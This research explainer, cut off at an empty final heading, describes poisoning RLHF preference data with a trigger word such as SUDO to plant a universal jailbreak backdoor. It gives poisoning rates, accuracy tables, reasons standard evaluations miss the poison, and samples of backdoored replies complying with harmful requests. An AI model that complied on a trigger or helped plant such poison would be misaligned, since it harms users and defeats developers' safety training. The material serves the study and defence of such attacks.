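# Trigger-Word Poisoning of Safety Training Data in Language Models

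## How safety training from human feedback works and where poison enters

Trigger-word poisoning is an attack on the data that developers use to make language models safe. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests partly from human judgements about which of two answers is better. If an attacker falsifies some of those judgements and puts the same secret word into every falsified example, the trained model can still refuse harmful requests normally but comply with them whenever the word appears.

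Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained several models of this kind and printed samples of their replies. In one test prompt, a user wants to ruin a friend's wardrobe and asks which insects would eat holes in the clothes. One model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on safety data that was 5% poisoned, or about 2,100 of some 42,500 examples. It replied "That is not okay". When the same prompt ended with the word SUDO, an allusion to the Unix command that lets a user run other commands with an administrator's powers, the model proposed aphids, a caterpillar or a moth. A model of the same size trained without poisoned data answered "Sorry, what?" both times, so the word does nothing by itself. It has to acquire its effect in training, and how it does so depends on how a model learns to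 refuse.

### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, a language model has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit afterwards, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the standard version.

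Safety training from human feedback begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people supply example answers and the model trains to imitate them. For a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$, training lowers the quantity $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to that answer. The lower this probability, the larger the quantity and the stronger the correction. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

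Comparing two finished answers is easier than writing a good one, so the developer next has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Each judgement yields a preference pair, which is a prompt with one answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

People cannot judge every answer the model will write during the rest of its training, so a second model learns to predict their judgements. This reward model is a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Its training is based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparing two items. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability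 $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this formula to language models by writing each strength as $e^r$, which makes the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores.

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 for the chosen answer gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model trains by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset:

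$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards the recorded order. The formula does not depend on whether that order reflects an honest judgement, so if someone swaps the labels, training pushes the scores the other way.

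In the last stage the language model trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

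The first term is the average score over the training prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ generates. The second term, also averaged over the prompts, penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Without it, PPO can push the language model toward odd answers that score well but that no person would prefer.

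Researchers choose the strength of the penalty by judgment. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used 0.3.

The penalty in the objective slows any large change in behaviour, including a change towards harmful answers caused by poisoning. PPO can also reinforce only answers that the model writes, so a corrupted reward model has little effect unless the language model sometimes produces a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reward modelling followed by PPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

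### The dataset behind most of the experiments

Collecting human comparisons is expensive, and researchers who study poisoned feedback mostly reuse one public dataset, HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Crowdworkers, most of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, talked with Anthropic's language models and saw two candidate replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they "red-teamed" the model, trying to provoke harmful replies, and picked the more *harmful* one to keep the conversation going in a bad direction. The dataset lists the less harmful reply as "chosen".

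The relevant part of the dataset is "harmless-base", which contains the red-teaming comparisons gathered with Anthropic's earliest model in the project. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on a different training method, reports 42,537 training pairs and 2,312 test pairs in it. The number of separate conversations is much smaller, since each usually contributes about four comparisons. Rando and Tramèr point out that the collection method suits an attacker because the annotator who wrote each prompt also ranked its two answers. A dishonest annotator could therefore put a secret word in the prompt and choose the label attached to it.

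Honest labels are noisy too. Anthropic did not screen its workers for judgement quality, and when its researchers labelled a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. OpenAI, which did screen its labellers, found that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The "chosen" label also means only that workers preferred an answer to the alternative, so a chosen answer can still be useless or harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read some 4,200 of the chosen answers in the harmlessness data by hand. Only 11.8% gave the desired response, either refusing on safety grounds or explaining why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had repeated the question, produced nonsense or asked for more information instead of answering.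 The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to rank the less bad answer higher and to accept non-answers to harmful requests. That probably accounts for the "Sorry, what?" of the unpoisoned model above.

An attacker could therefore realistically hide poisoned examples in the dataset. It is meant to contain harmful prompts and harmful answers, so finding them there raises no suspicion, and a few hundred swapped labels do not stand out among thousands of doubtful ones.

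### Poison, backdoors, jailbreaks and noise

Data poisoning is changing or adding training examples to change what a model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it by the attacker's control over part of the training data. In label flipping, a restricted form of poisoning, the attacker alters only the labels, which for preference pairs means swapping "chosen" and "rejected". The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that the attacker has altered. It is hard to interpret unless the dataset is named, because 5% of the harmlessness data is a much smaller share of everything a developer trains on.

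A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which here is a word or phrase. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or normal users would set off the backdoor and notice it. Most earlier backdoors in language models were designed for narrow aims, such as making a model write negatively about one named entity. A universal jailbreak backdoor instead makes the model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including kinds that never occurred in the poisoned data.

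A backdoor planted in training data differs from an ordinary jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. Writing a jailbreak requires only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send prompts to the finished model, but the attacker has to find a weakness that training left by accident. Creating a backdoor requires access to the training data, possibly months before anyone deploys the model, but the attacker then has no need to search for a weakness. Both attacks may have the same effect on the model's answers, but they require different defences, because filtering known jailbreak prompts does not help against a trigger word that only the attacker knows.

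Poisoned labels also differ from merely wrong ones, although a single swapped pair looks the same either way. Researchers who want to know how well a training method copes with careless annotators flip labels at random. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps each preference pair in the helpfulness data with a fixed probability, whatever its prompt contains. The Bradley–Terry loss shows why such noise is fairly benign. Suppose that one answer is plainly better and that a share $q$ of the labels nevertheless favours the worse one. The loss is then lowest when the better answer leads by

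$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With 5% of labels wrong, the best lead is about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the right answer. The lead shrinks as errors accumulate, but it vanishes only when half the labels are wrong. If the same number of wrong labels all fall on prompts that contain the trigger, $q$ is 100% among those prompts and zero among the rest. On the triggered prompts, the loss then keeps falling as the *worse* answer's lead grows. A reward model that can detect a single word can fit both groups without conflict. Real annotators are messier than this, but the calculation explains how errors that would barely matter if scattered can reverse a model's judgement when they are concentrated on one word. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it.

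### Two ways to measure a backdoor

The more direct measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. Sanderson and colleagues ran 250 test requests with and without the trigger and inspected the responses for compliance. They counted refusals and nonsense as failures of the attack. The rate without the trigger matters just as much, because a model that complies with everything has no backdoor, and any routine test would show that it is unsafe.

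A yes-or-no count of compliance does not measure how harmful an answer is. Sanderson and colleagues count the sentence "I'm here to help with that request" on its own as compliance, just as they would a page of working instructions. They therefore also report a measure from Rando and Tramèr, the score that a reward model trained on clean data gives to the answers. Rando and Tramèr drew 224 prompts from the test set, collected each model's answers with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean 7-billion-parameter reward model. They deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring so that only the answers could cause a difference in scores. A lower score with the trigger means more harmful answers, and according to Sanderson and colleagues, the score tends to fall further as the harmful detail increases.

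Reward scores from different studies cannot be compared, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores and would be unchanged if ten were added to every score. The scores can also be wrong. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model picked the answer that the human annotator preferred in about 73% of test pairs, which is good for this dataset but leaves plenty of room for error on any single answer.

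More awkwardly, it inherits the dataset's tolerance for non-answers. Rando and Tramèr print samples from models trained with 10% of harmless-base poisoned. In these samples, the reply to most harmful prompts without the trigger is just three dots. The average score on clean prompts still held up as the poisoning rate rose, so by that measure the model was as safe as before, but a developer who read its replies would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

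Neither measure captures whether the harmful answer is useful. In the opening example, for instance, the model first offered aphids, which eat plants. Both measures also require the evaluator to know the trigger, so they suit researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. A developer who only suspects a backdoor has no triggered prompts to test.

### Where an outsider's data can enter

RLHF takes in data from other people at several points, and what those people control differs from one to the next.

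| Stage | Data that goes in | What an outsider may control |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | The prompt and the whole answer |
| Preference pairs and reward model | Prompts with two ranked answers | The prompt and the ranking; a model usually writes the answers |
| PPO | Prompts only | The prompt; the reward model supplies the scores |

An outsider can influence the model most directly through supervised fine-tuning, because the model imitates whatever answer is in the data. A preference annotator can only choose between the two answers shown, so they can't promote a harmful answer unless at least one of the two is harmful.

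No person labels anything in the PPO stage, so an attacker can influence it only through the reward model and the prompts. The developer's choice of prompts therefore matters. Bai and colleagues reused about 137,000 prompts from their preference data and added 369,000 generated by a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI drew all 31,000 of its PPO prompts from customers who had tried earlier models through its website, and that it limited each user to 200 prompts across its prompt dataset.

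Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses all of the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, and they call this assumption crucial. The reused prompts contain the trigger, so PPO repeatedly trains the language model on triggered requests, using a reward model that scores harmful replies higher. If the prompts come from somewhere else, the reward model may contain a working backdoor while the trigger never appears in the language model's PPO training.

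## The SUDO experiment: reversing the reward model

Rando and Tramèr introduced the idea of planting a universal jailbreak backdoor through human feedback in a study released in November 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Earlier in 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues had used about 100 poisoned examples to plant backdoors with narrow aims through supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, the poisoned data must first corrupt the reward model. This took only about 200 flipped pairs, roughly a tenth of the number needed to carry the backdoor into the chat model.

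### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the study is an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the model's answers, but can't edit those answers or add others. Rando and Tramèr assume that the model has had no safety training, so it often gives a harmful answer. The attacker writes a harmful request, puts the trigger at the end and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. Anthropic told its red-teaming workers to pick the more harmful reply, so a dishonest worker there would have had to pick the less harmful one to produce the same preference data.

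Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, analyse a weaker annotator who can change labels but not prompts, which they consider arguably the most realistic case. This annotator cannot add a secret word and has to steer the model by choosing which comparisons to flip. The paper derives bounds on the minimum number of flips this takes. Which attacker is more realistic depends on how a developer collects data.

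Let $x$ be a harmful prompt, $y_{\text{safe}}$ the answer that an honest annotator would prefer, and $y_{\text{harm}}$ the other answer. The attack on the reward model succeeds if both of these inequalities hold:

$$r(x,\, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(x,\, y_{\text{harm}})$$

$$r(x + \text{SUDO},\, y_{\text{safe}}) < r(x + \text{SUDO},\, y_{\text{harm}})$$

Any sound reward model satisfies the first line. The second requires the opposite order for the same two answers, though only the word at the end of the prompt has changed.

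### The experiment

Recruiting annotators for a fresh round of data collection would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker with harmless-base, the red-teaming part of Anthropic's public dataset. They picked some of its preference pairs, at random in most runs, added SUDO to the end of each prompt and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The poisoning rates ran from 0.5% of harmless-base, or 212 pairs, to 10%, or 4,253 pairs. (In one place the paper gives the rate for the 212 pairs as 0.05%, which is a slip.)

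The experiment used Meta's LLaMA-2 language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, then trained it as a reward model on the harmlessness comparisons alone. For simplicity, they left the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data too, so each poisoned reward model started from a language model already trained to imitate harmful answers after SUDO. That may have made the backdoor easier to learn, although Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean.

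The simulation also differs from a real attack in that it used prompts honest workers had written for other models, whereas a real attacker could write prompts to suit the target model. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently if a developer collected comparisons during training. They do not say whether it would work better or worse, and one could argue for either.

They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the human annotator preferred. Each model took the test twice, on about 2,200 pairs with clean prompts and on the same pairs with SUDO after every prompt. The labels were the original human ones both times. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the results include these:

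| Poisoned share of harmless-base | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on clean prompts | Accuracy on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% |

After SUDO, the poisoned reward model's accuracy on 2,200 pairs of answers was 42.5%. If the poison had only made the model unable to tell a safe answer from a harmful one, accuracy would have been about 50%, the score expected from guessing, and chance would move that score by only about two points either way. The lower accuracy means that the model could still distinguish the two answers but tended to rank the harmful one higher, which is a partial reversal.

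Even a complete reversal would not bring accuracy down to zero, because the reward model's judgement differs from the human label on about a quarter of the clean pairs, and reversing those judgements would make them match. The model with 5% poison is 74.4% accurate on clean prompts, so a complete reversal would give it 100 − 74.4 = 25.6% on triggered prompts. Its actual accuracy of 28.2% is already close to that minimum, which explains why doubling the poison to 10% lowered accuracy by only one more point, to 27.2%.

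Other researchers have since used the poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr published to count reversals pair by pair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined only the harmlessness pairs that the 7-billion-parameter reward model with 10% poison ranked correctly without the trigger. Adding SUDO reversed 92.5% of them, or 1,580 pairs, with no search and no change to the answers. The same study also tried to reverse this model's rankings by rewording the answers without changing their meaning. Another language model rewrote the words that most affected the score, in up to 15 rounds per pair, which reversed 30.7%.

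The poison also changes how strongly the reward model prefers one answer. For each test pair, Rando and Tramèr plotted how far the safe answer outscored the harmful one on the clean prompt against the same difference on the triggered prompt. In the unpoisoned models the two differences rise together, as expected if the trigger word has no effect. As the poisoning rate grows, the relation turns negative and steadily strengthens, so the pairs with the strongest preference for the safe answer on the clean prompt show the strongest preference for the harmful one on the triggered prompt. PPO trains the chat model on these scores, so a reward model that strongly prefers harmful answers does more damage than one that slightly prefers them.

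None of this shows up in an ordinary evaluation. The poisoned 7-billion-parameter models were slightly more accurate on clean prompts than the clean one, so a developer who checked only that figure would have no reason to look further. Setting aside part of the collected data for testing would not help much either, because the triggered pairs in the test portion would also have flipped labels, and the evaluation would count the reversed ranking as correct. At 5% poison, the reward model would agree with those flipped labels about 72% of the time, against 74% for the unflipped labels on the other pairs, so the poisoned pairs would not stand out.

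### Why flipped labels work better with a trigger

The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain how so few labels can have such an effect. Suppose the reward model already gives the safe answer a lead of 2 points, so that a correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.13 and a flipped one a loss of 2.13. How hard a pair pushes on the scores during training depends on the slope of the loss. Write $d$ for the score of the answer labelled "chosen" minus the score of the other one. Then

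$$L = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = -\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big) = -\sigma(-d)$$

The size of this slope, $\sigma(-d)$, is the pair's gradient weight. It equals the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label, so training changes the model most when its prediction contradicts the label. The correctly labelled pair has a $d$ of 2 and a weight of 0.12. Flipping the label changes $d$ to −2 and raises the weight to 0.88, more than seven times as much.

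Without a trigger, this advantage is soon used up. Suppose the flipped pairs are scattered among correctly labelled pairs of the same kind, all with a lead of 2. Both groups then push on the same scores in opposite directions. If a share $q$ of the labels is flipped, the lead begins to shrink only when

$$0.88\,q > 0.12\,(1-q)$$

which requires about 12% of the labels to be flipped. At 0.5%, the correct pairs together push about 27 times as hard as the flipped ones. The model might still memorise a few of the flipped pairs, but that would not change its judgement of other prompts.

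Experiments with random flipping support this. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the dataset that includes harmless-base. Flipping 10% of the labels, about 16,000 pairs, lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels flipped and reached chance only at 50%. Rando and Tramèr's 212 flips lowered accuracy by about 31 points on triggered prompts. The models and test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain.

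Random flips also do a different kind of damage, making the reward model unsure. As Wu increased the noise, the model made fewer confident correct judgements but no more confident wrong ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same pattern on four preference datasets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up fairly well until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, while the models' predictions drifted towards 50:50. Their least robust combination, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model (the same kind that Rando and Tramèr used) trained on HH-RLHF, kept 78.9% of its best accuracy with 30% of its labels flipped. Nothing in these results resembles the reversal that SUDO produces.

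A shared trigger removes the conflict between flipped and honest labels. Let $D$ be the safe answer's lead on a clean prompt and $G$ the change in that lead when SUDO follows the prompt. The losses are then

$$L_{\text{clean}} = -\log \sigma(D), \qquad L_{\text{poisoned}} = -\log \sigma\big(-(D + G)\big)$$

With $D = 2$ and $G = -4$, the safe answer leads by 2 points without the trigger word and trails by 2 points with it. The loss is 0.13 in both cases, so the reward model fits the correct and the falsified labels equally well. Only the poisoned pairs contain the word, so no correct label counteracts their effect on $G$. The poisoned pairs also tend to lower $D$, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the clean pairs outnumber them by about 200 to one and keep $D$ from changing much.

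This is an idealisation, because the same weights in a neural network produce both $D$ and $G$. In principle, the poison could therefore worsen the model's judgement on clean prompts, but accuracy on clean prompts stays steady, which suggests that the poison has little effect on them.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so raising every score after SUDO would not lower it. To fit the poisoned pairs, training has to change how the two answers score relative to each other. The reward model could do this by memorising all 212 pairs, but it also reversed the ranking of test pairs that were not in the training data, so it must have learned something more general. The most likely explanation is that it already had an internal measure of how harmful an answer is, which it needs for the clean pairs, and that reversing this measure after SUDO was the simplest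 change that fitted the poisoned ones.

The reversal may go beyond harmfulness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested the model with 10% poison on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. Each pair matched a good answer from the dataset with a poor one from a language model. Without the trigger, the reward model scored the good answer higher in 63.6% of pairs. Adding SUDO reversed 96.9% of those rankings, although the attacker had falsified only judgements about harm. The reward model may have been responding to some feature of style that good answers tend to share, rather than to truth. Either way, the trigger seems to have reversed its rankings in general, at least at this high poisoning rate.

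### Which examples, which word, which model

If the reward model learns a general reversal, it should not matter much which pairs are poisoned. Rando and Tramèr compared three ways of choosing them. The first attacker poisons pairs at random. The second, called the oracle, poisons only the pairs in which the harmful answer is most clearly worse, according to a reward model trained on clean data. The third poisons only conversations about a single topic, such as murder. The table gives the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter reward models on triggered prompts, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

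| Poisoned share of harmless-base | Random pairs | Clearest harmful pairs | One topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Rando and Tramèr describe the three attackers as comparable, which is fair at 5% poison but less so at lower rates. At 0.5%, only the random attacker clearly reversed the ranking. The oracle attacker brought accuracy down to about chance, and the single-topic attacker left it slightly above. Their main finding that 0.5% is enough therefore depends on how the attacker picks the pairs. At 3% the order changes, and both selective attackers do better than the random one. Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs, since there is only one figure for each setting. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, for instance, triggered accuracy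 rose from 29.5% to 31.4% when the poison increased from 3% to 4%, although more poison would be expected to lower it.

Picking the clearest cases helps so little partly because the gradient weight can never exceed 1. A flipped pair has a weight of 0.5 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.88 if the safe answer led by 2 points, and 0.98 if it led by 4.

In the single-topic experiment, every poisoned pair came from conversations about one subject. At a 3% poisoning rate, accuracy still fell to 30.2% on a test set that covered all kinds of harmful requests, so the reward model had extended the reversal to subjects that never appeared with the trigger in training.

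The choice of trigger made little difference either. Rando and Tramèr repeated the experiment with six others, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks, strings of random-looking characters and run-together phrases, one of which described the intended behaviour. Accuracy on clean and triggered prompts followed a similar pattern for all seven triggers. The attack therefore does not depend on the meaning of SUDO, which suggests special permission.

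The larger model did not resist poisoning any better. The 13-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.3% on triggered prompts when trained without poisoned data, 45.1% when 0.5% of harmless-base was poisoned, and 28.7% when 5% was. These scores are within about three points of the smaller model's. Rando and Tramèr conclude only that they see no clear sign that size protects a model, and that larger models would need testing. Their caution is right, since the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one.

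## The SUDO experiment: from the reward model to the chat model

Users never interact with the reward model, so corrupting it doesn't harm them directly. It only scores answers while PPO trains the chat model, which has to learn the backdoor from those scores. Rando and Tramèr found this step much harder than corrupting the reward model, for which 212 flipped pairs were enough. The chat model didn't learn the backdoor until they had poisoned about 5% of harmless-base, or some 2,100 pairs.

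### Why the chat model does not simply follow the scores

PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chat model writes one, however high the reward model would score it.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, the chat model gives either a harmful answer, with probability $p$, or a safe one, and that the reward model scores the harmful answer $\Delta$ points higher. Training changes $p$ by adjusting an underlying number $\theta$, with $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The average score is the safe answer's score plus $p\Delta$, so the pull towards the harmful answer is

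$$\frac{\partial (p\,\Delta)}{\partial \theta} = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If the model already gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, the pull is $0.21\,\Delta$. If it gives it only 1% of the time, the pull is roughly $0.01\,\Delta$, about 21 times weaker, even though the reward model's preference is the same.

Triggered prompts are also scarce. At 5% poisoning, about 2,100 of the training prompts contain SUDO. If the model writes one answer to each and 30% of the answers are harmful, PPO has about 640 harmful answers to reinforce. If 1% are harmful, it has about 21. At 0.5% poisoning, the same 1% rate produces two.

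Training on clean prompts works against the backdoor. Even the poisoned reward model prefers safe answers to these prompts, so PPO makes safe answers more likely. The same network answers both kinds of prompt, so until it learns to treat prompts containing SUDO differently, this training also lowers $p$ on triggered prompts. PPO probably has to reward enough harmful answers before $p$ falls close to zero, because after that the model produces too few of them to learn the backdoor.

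The KL penalty is a further obstacle, but how serious it is depends heavily on its strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best possible solution to the penalised objective for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Comparing the harmful answer with the safe one gives

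$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)}\; e^{\,\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a harmful answer leads by 2 points and the starting model gives it 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 7, and the best solution still gives that answer only 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value that Sanderson and colleagues used, the factor is nearly 800 and the share rises to 89%. At Anthropic's 0.001, the penalty has almost no effect. So unless the penalty is strong or harmful answers are extremely rare at the start, training against a reversed reward model should eventually produce a chat model that usually gives harmful answers. When it doesn't, the more likely reason is that training stopped well short of the best solution.

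Reinforcement learning may also inherently favour small changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. It found that when a model learns from its own answers, training tends towards the solution of the new task that is closest to the starting model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. The paper studied why models forget old skills, not poisoning, but its finding suggests that the SUDO model could easily settle on being cautious everywhere, since this loses points only on the few prompts that contain the trigger.

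The experiment tested little of this explanation directly. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning because, once PPO begins, the attacker controls neither the answers nor their scores. They also suggest that a higher poisoning rate helps by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the model more chances to produce harmful answers. In their main runs, the reward model's confidence and the number of triggered prompts rise together. They did not pair a thoroughly reversed reward model with a small number of triggered prompts, which would have shown which matters more. Nor do they report how often the starting model gave harmful answers. They varied the poisoning rate, the size of the chat model, the length of training and the choice of data.

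### The backdoor appears at 5%

Rando and Tramèr trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 7-billion-parameter reward models for both sizes to save computing. They ran PPO for one epoch, a single pass through the prompts, and added a term to its objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text, to preserve its general abilities. They tested each model on the 224 prompts, with and without SUDO, and scored the answers with the clean reward model.

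Without poison, PPO raised scores well above those of models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and adding SUDO to prompts made no difference. With poison, according to the paper, a gap between scores on triggered and clean prompts emerges at 5% poisoning and widens at 10%. This held for both model sizes, while the average score on clean prompts stayed level. Models of both sizes were trained with reward models of the same size, so the comparison is only a weak test of whether scale protects a model.

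The printed samples cover eight randomly drawn harmful prompts. At 4% poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter model answers all eight clean prompts with "Please don't do this", and all eight triggered ones with the same sentence or a close variant. At 5%, it at least partly complies with most of the triggered requests, though it still refuses one outright.

The reward models behind these two chat models had similar accuracy on triggered prompts, 30.4% at 4% poisoning and 28.2% at 5%, so both had almost completely reversed their rankings. The 4% chat model therefore kept answering triggered prompts with a reply that its own reward model would probably have ranked below a harmful one. This would happen if ordinary safety training took effect before the backdoor did. The model had settled on one safe sentence for every prompt and no longer wrote anything else that PPO could reward. A less confident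 reversal at 4% may also have contributed.

The jump may also look sharper than it was. Rando and Tramèr used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so each prompt yields one fixed answer. A model that would comply with a triggered request three times in ten under random sampling could look entirely safe under this test. The 5% figure is best read as the poisoning rate at which compliance becomes the model's default reply. An attacker who can ask the same question repeatedly might need less poison, but Rando and Tramèr did not test this.

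The stronger backdoor at 10% is also not clearly more useful to an attacker. In the samples, the 13-billion-parameter model answers six of the eight triggered requests with only a phrase of agreement, such as "Sure thing!" or "Got it!". At 5%, the same model at least named an insect for the friend's wardrobe. The paper measures success only by scores and does not count how many answers comply or how many would help anyone. A clean reward model can give a very low score to a cheerful agreement to a terrible request, so the widening gap may partly reflect how eagerly the model agrees.

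The backdoor is also better hidden at 5%. Without the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly replies with short protests like "That is not true", rather than the three dots seen at 10%. These replies are clumsy, but no clumsier than the unpoisoned model's "Sorry, what?"

### Variations at 3%

Rando and Tramèr then changed one element at a time while keeping the poisoning rate at 3%, or about 1,280 pairs. The standard attack on the 7-billion-parameter model fails at that rate.

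At a 3% poisoning rate, training for two epochs was enough to make the attack succeed, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. The model encountered the trigger about 2,550 times in two passes over 1,280 triggered prompts, compared with 2,100 times in the single pass at 5%. Because more encounters produced a weaker backdoor, Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the model sees. However, the reward model was also less thoroughly reversed at 3%, with 38.2% accuracy on triggered prompts against 28.2% at 5%, and that alone could account for the weaker backdoor. The run does show that the 5% threshold depends on how long PPO lasts.

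When all the poisoned conversations were about murder, the chat model complied with most triggered requests on that subject, but the spread to other kinds of harm was limited. By contrast, when the reward model was poisoned on a single topic at the same 3% rate, its reversal extended to other kinds of harmful requests.

The reuse of prompts is a likely explanation, since every PPO prompt containing SUDO was about murder. The reward model would presumably have given high scores to harmful answers to SUDO prompts about theft or fraud, but PPO included no such prompts, so the chat model was never rewarded for those answers.

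A further run at 3% poisoned only the most harmful conversations, as judged by a clean reward model. Choosing pairs this way had reversed the reward model almost as fully at 3% (29.0% accuracy) as random poisoning did at 5%, so if the strength of the reversal were what limited the attack, this run should have produced a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr plot its scores, but they discuss it together with the murder experiment and claim success only for "a narrow attack for a specific topic". It would be unwise to count this run as a success or a failure.

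In the last variation, Rando and Tramèr added helpfulness data. They suspected that training only for harmlessness might cause mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same reply to everything, and that a model that had learned to abstain would produce no harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. They trained a reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons and ran PPO on prompts from both, but the backdoor generalised no better.

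That result is only partial evidence against their suspicion. Helpfulness prompts teach the model to answer ordinary questions, which it can do while still refusing every harmful request, with or without the trigger. The extra prompts would also have made the trigger rarer, unless the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset.

### Whether RLHF makes the backdoor universal

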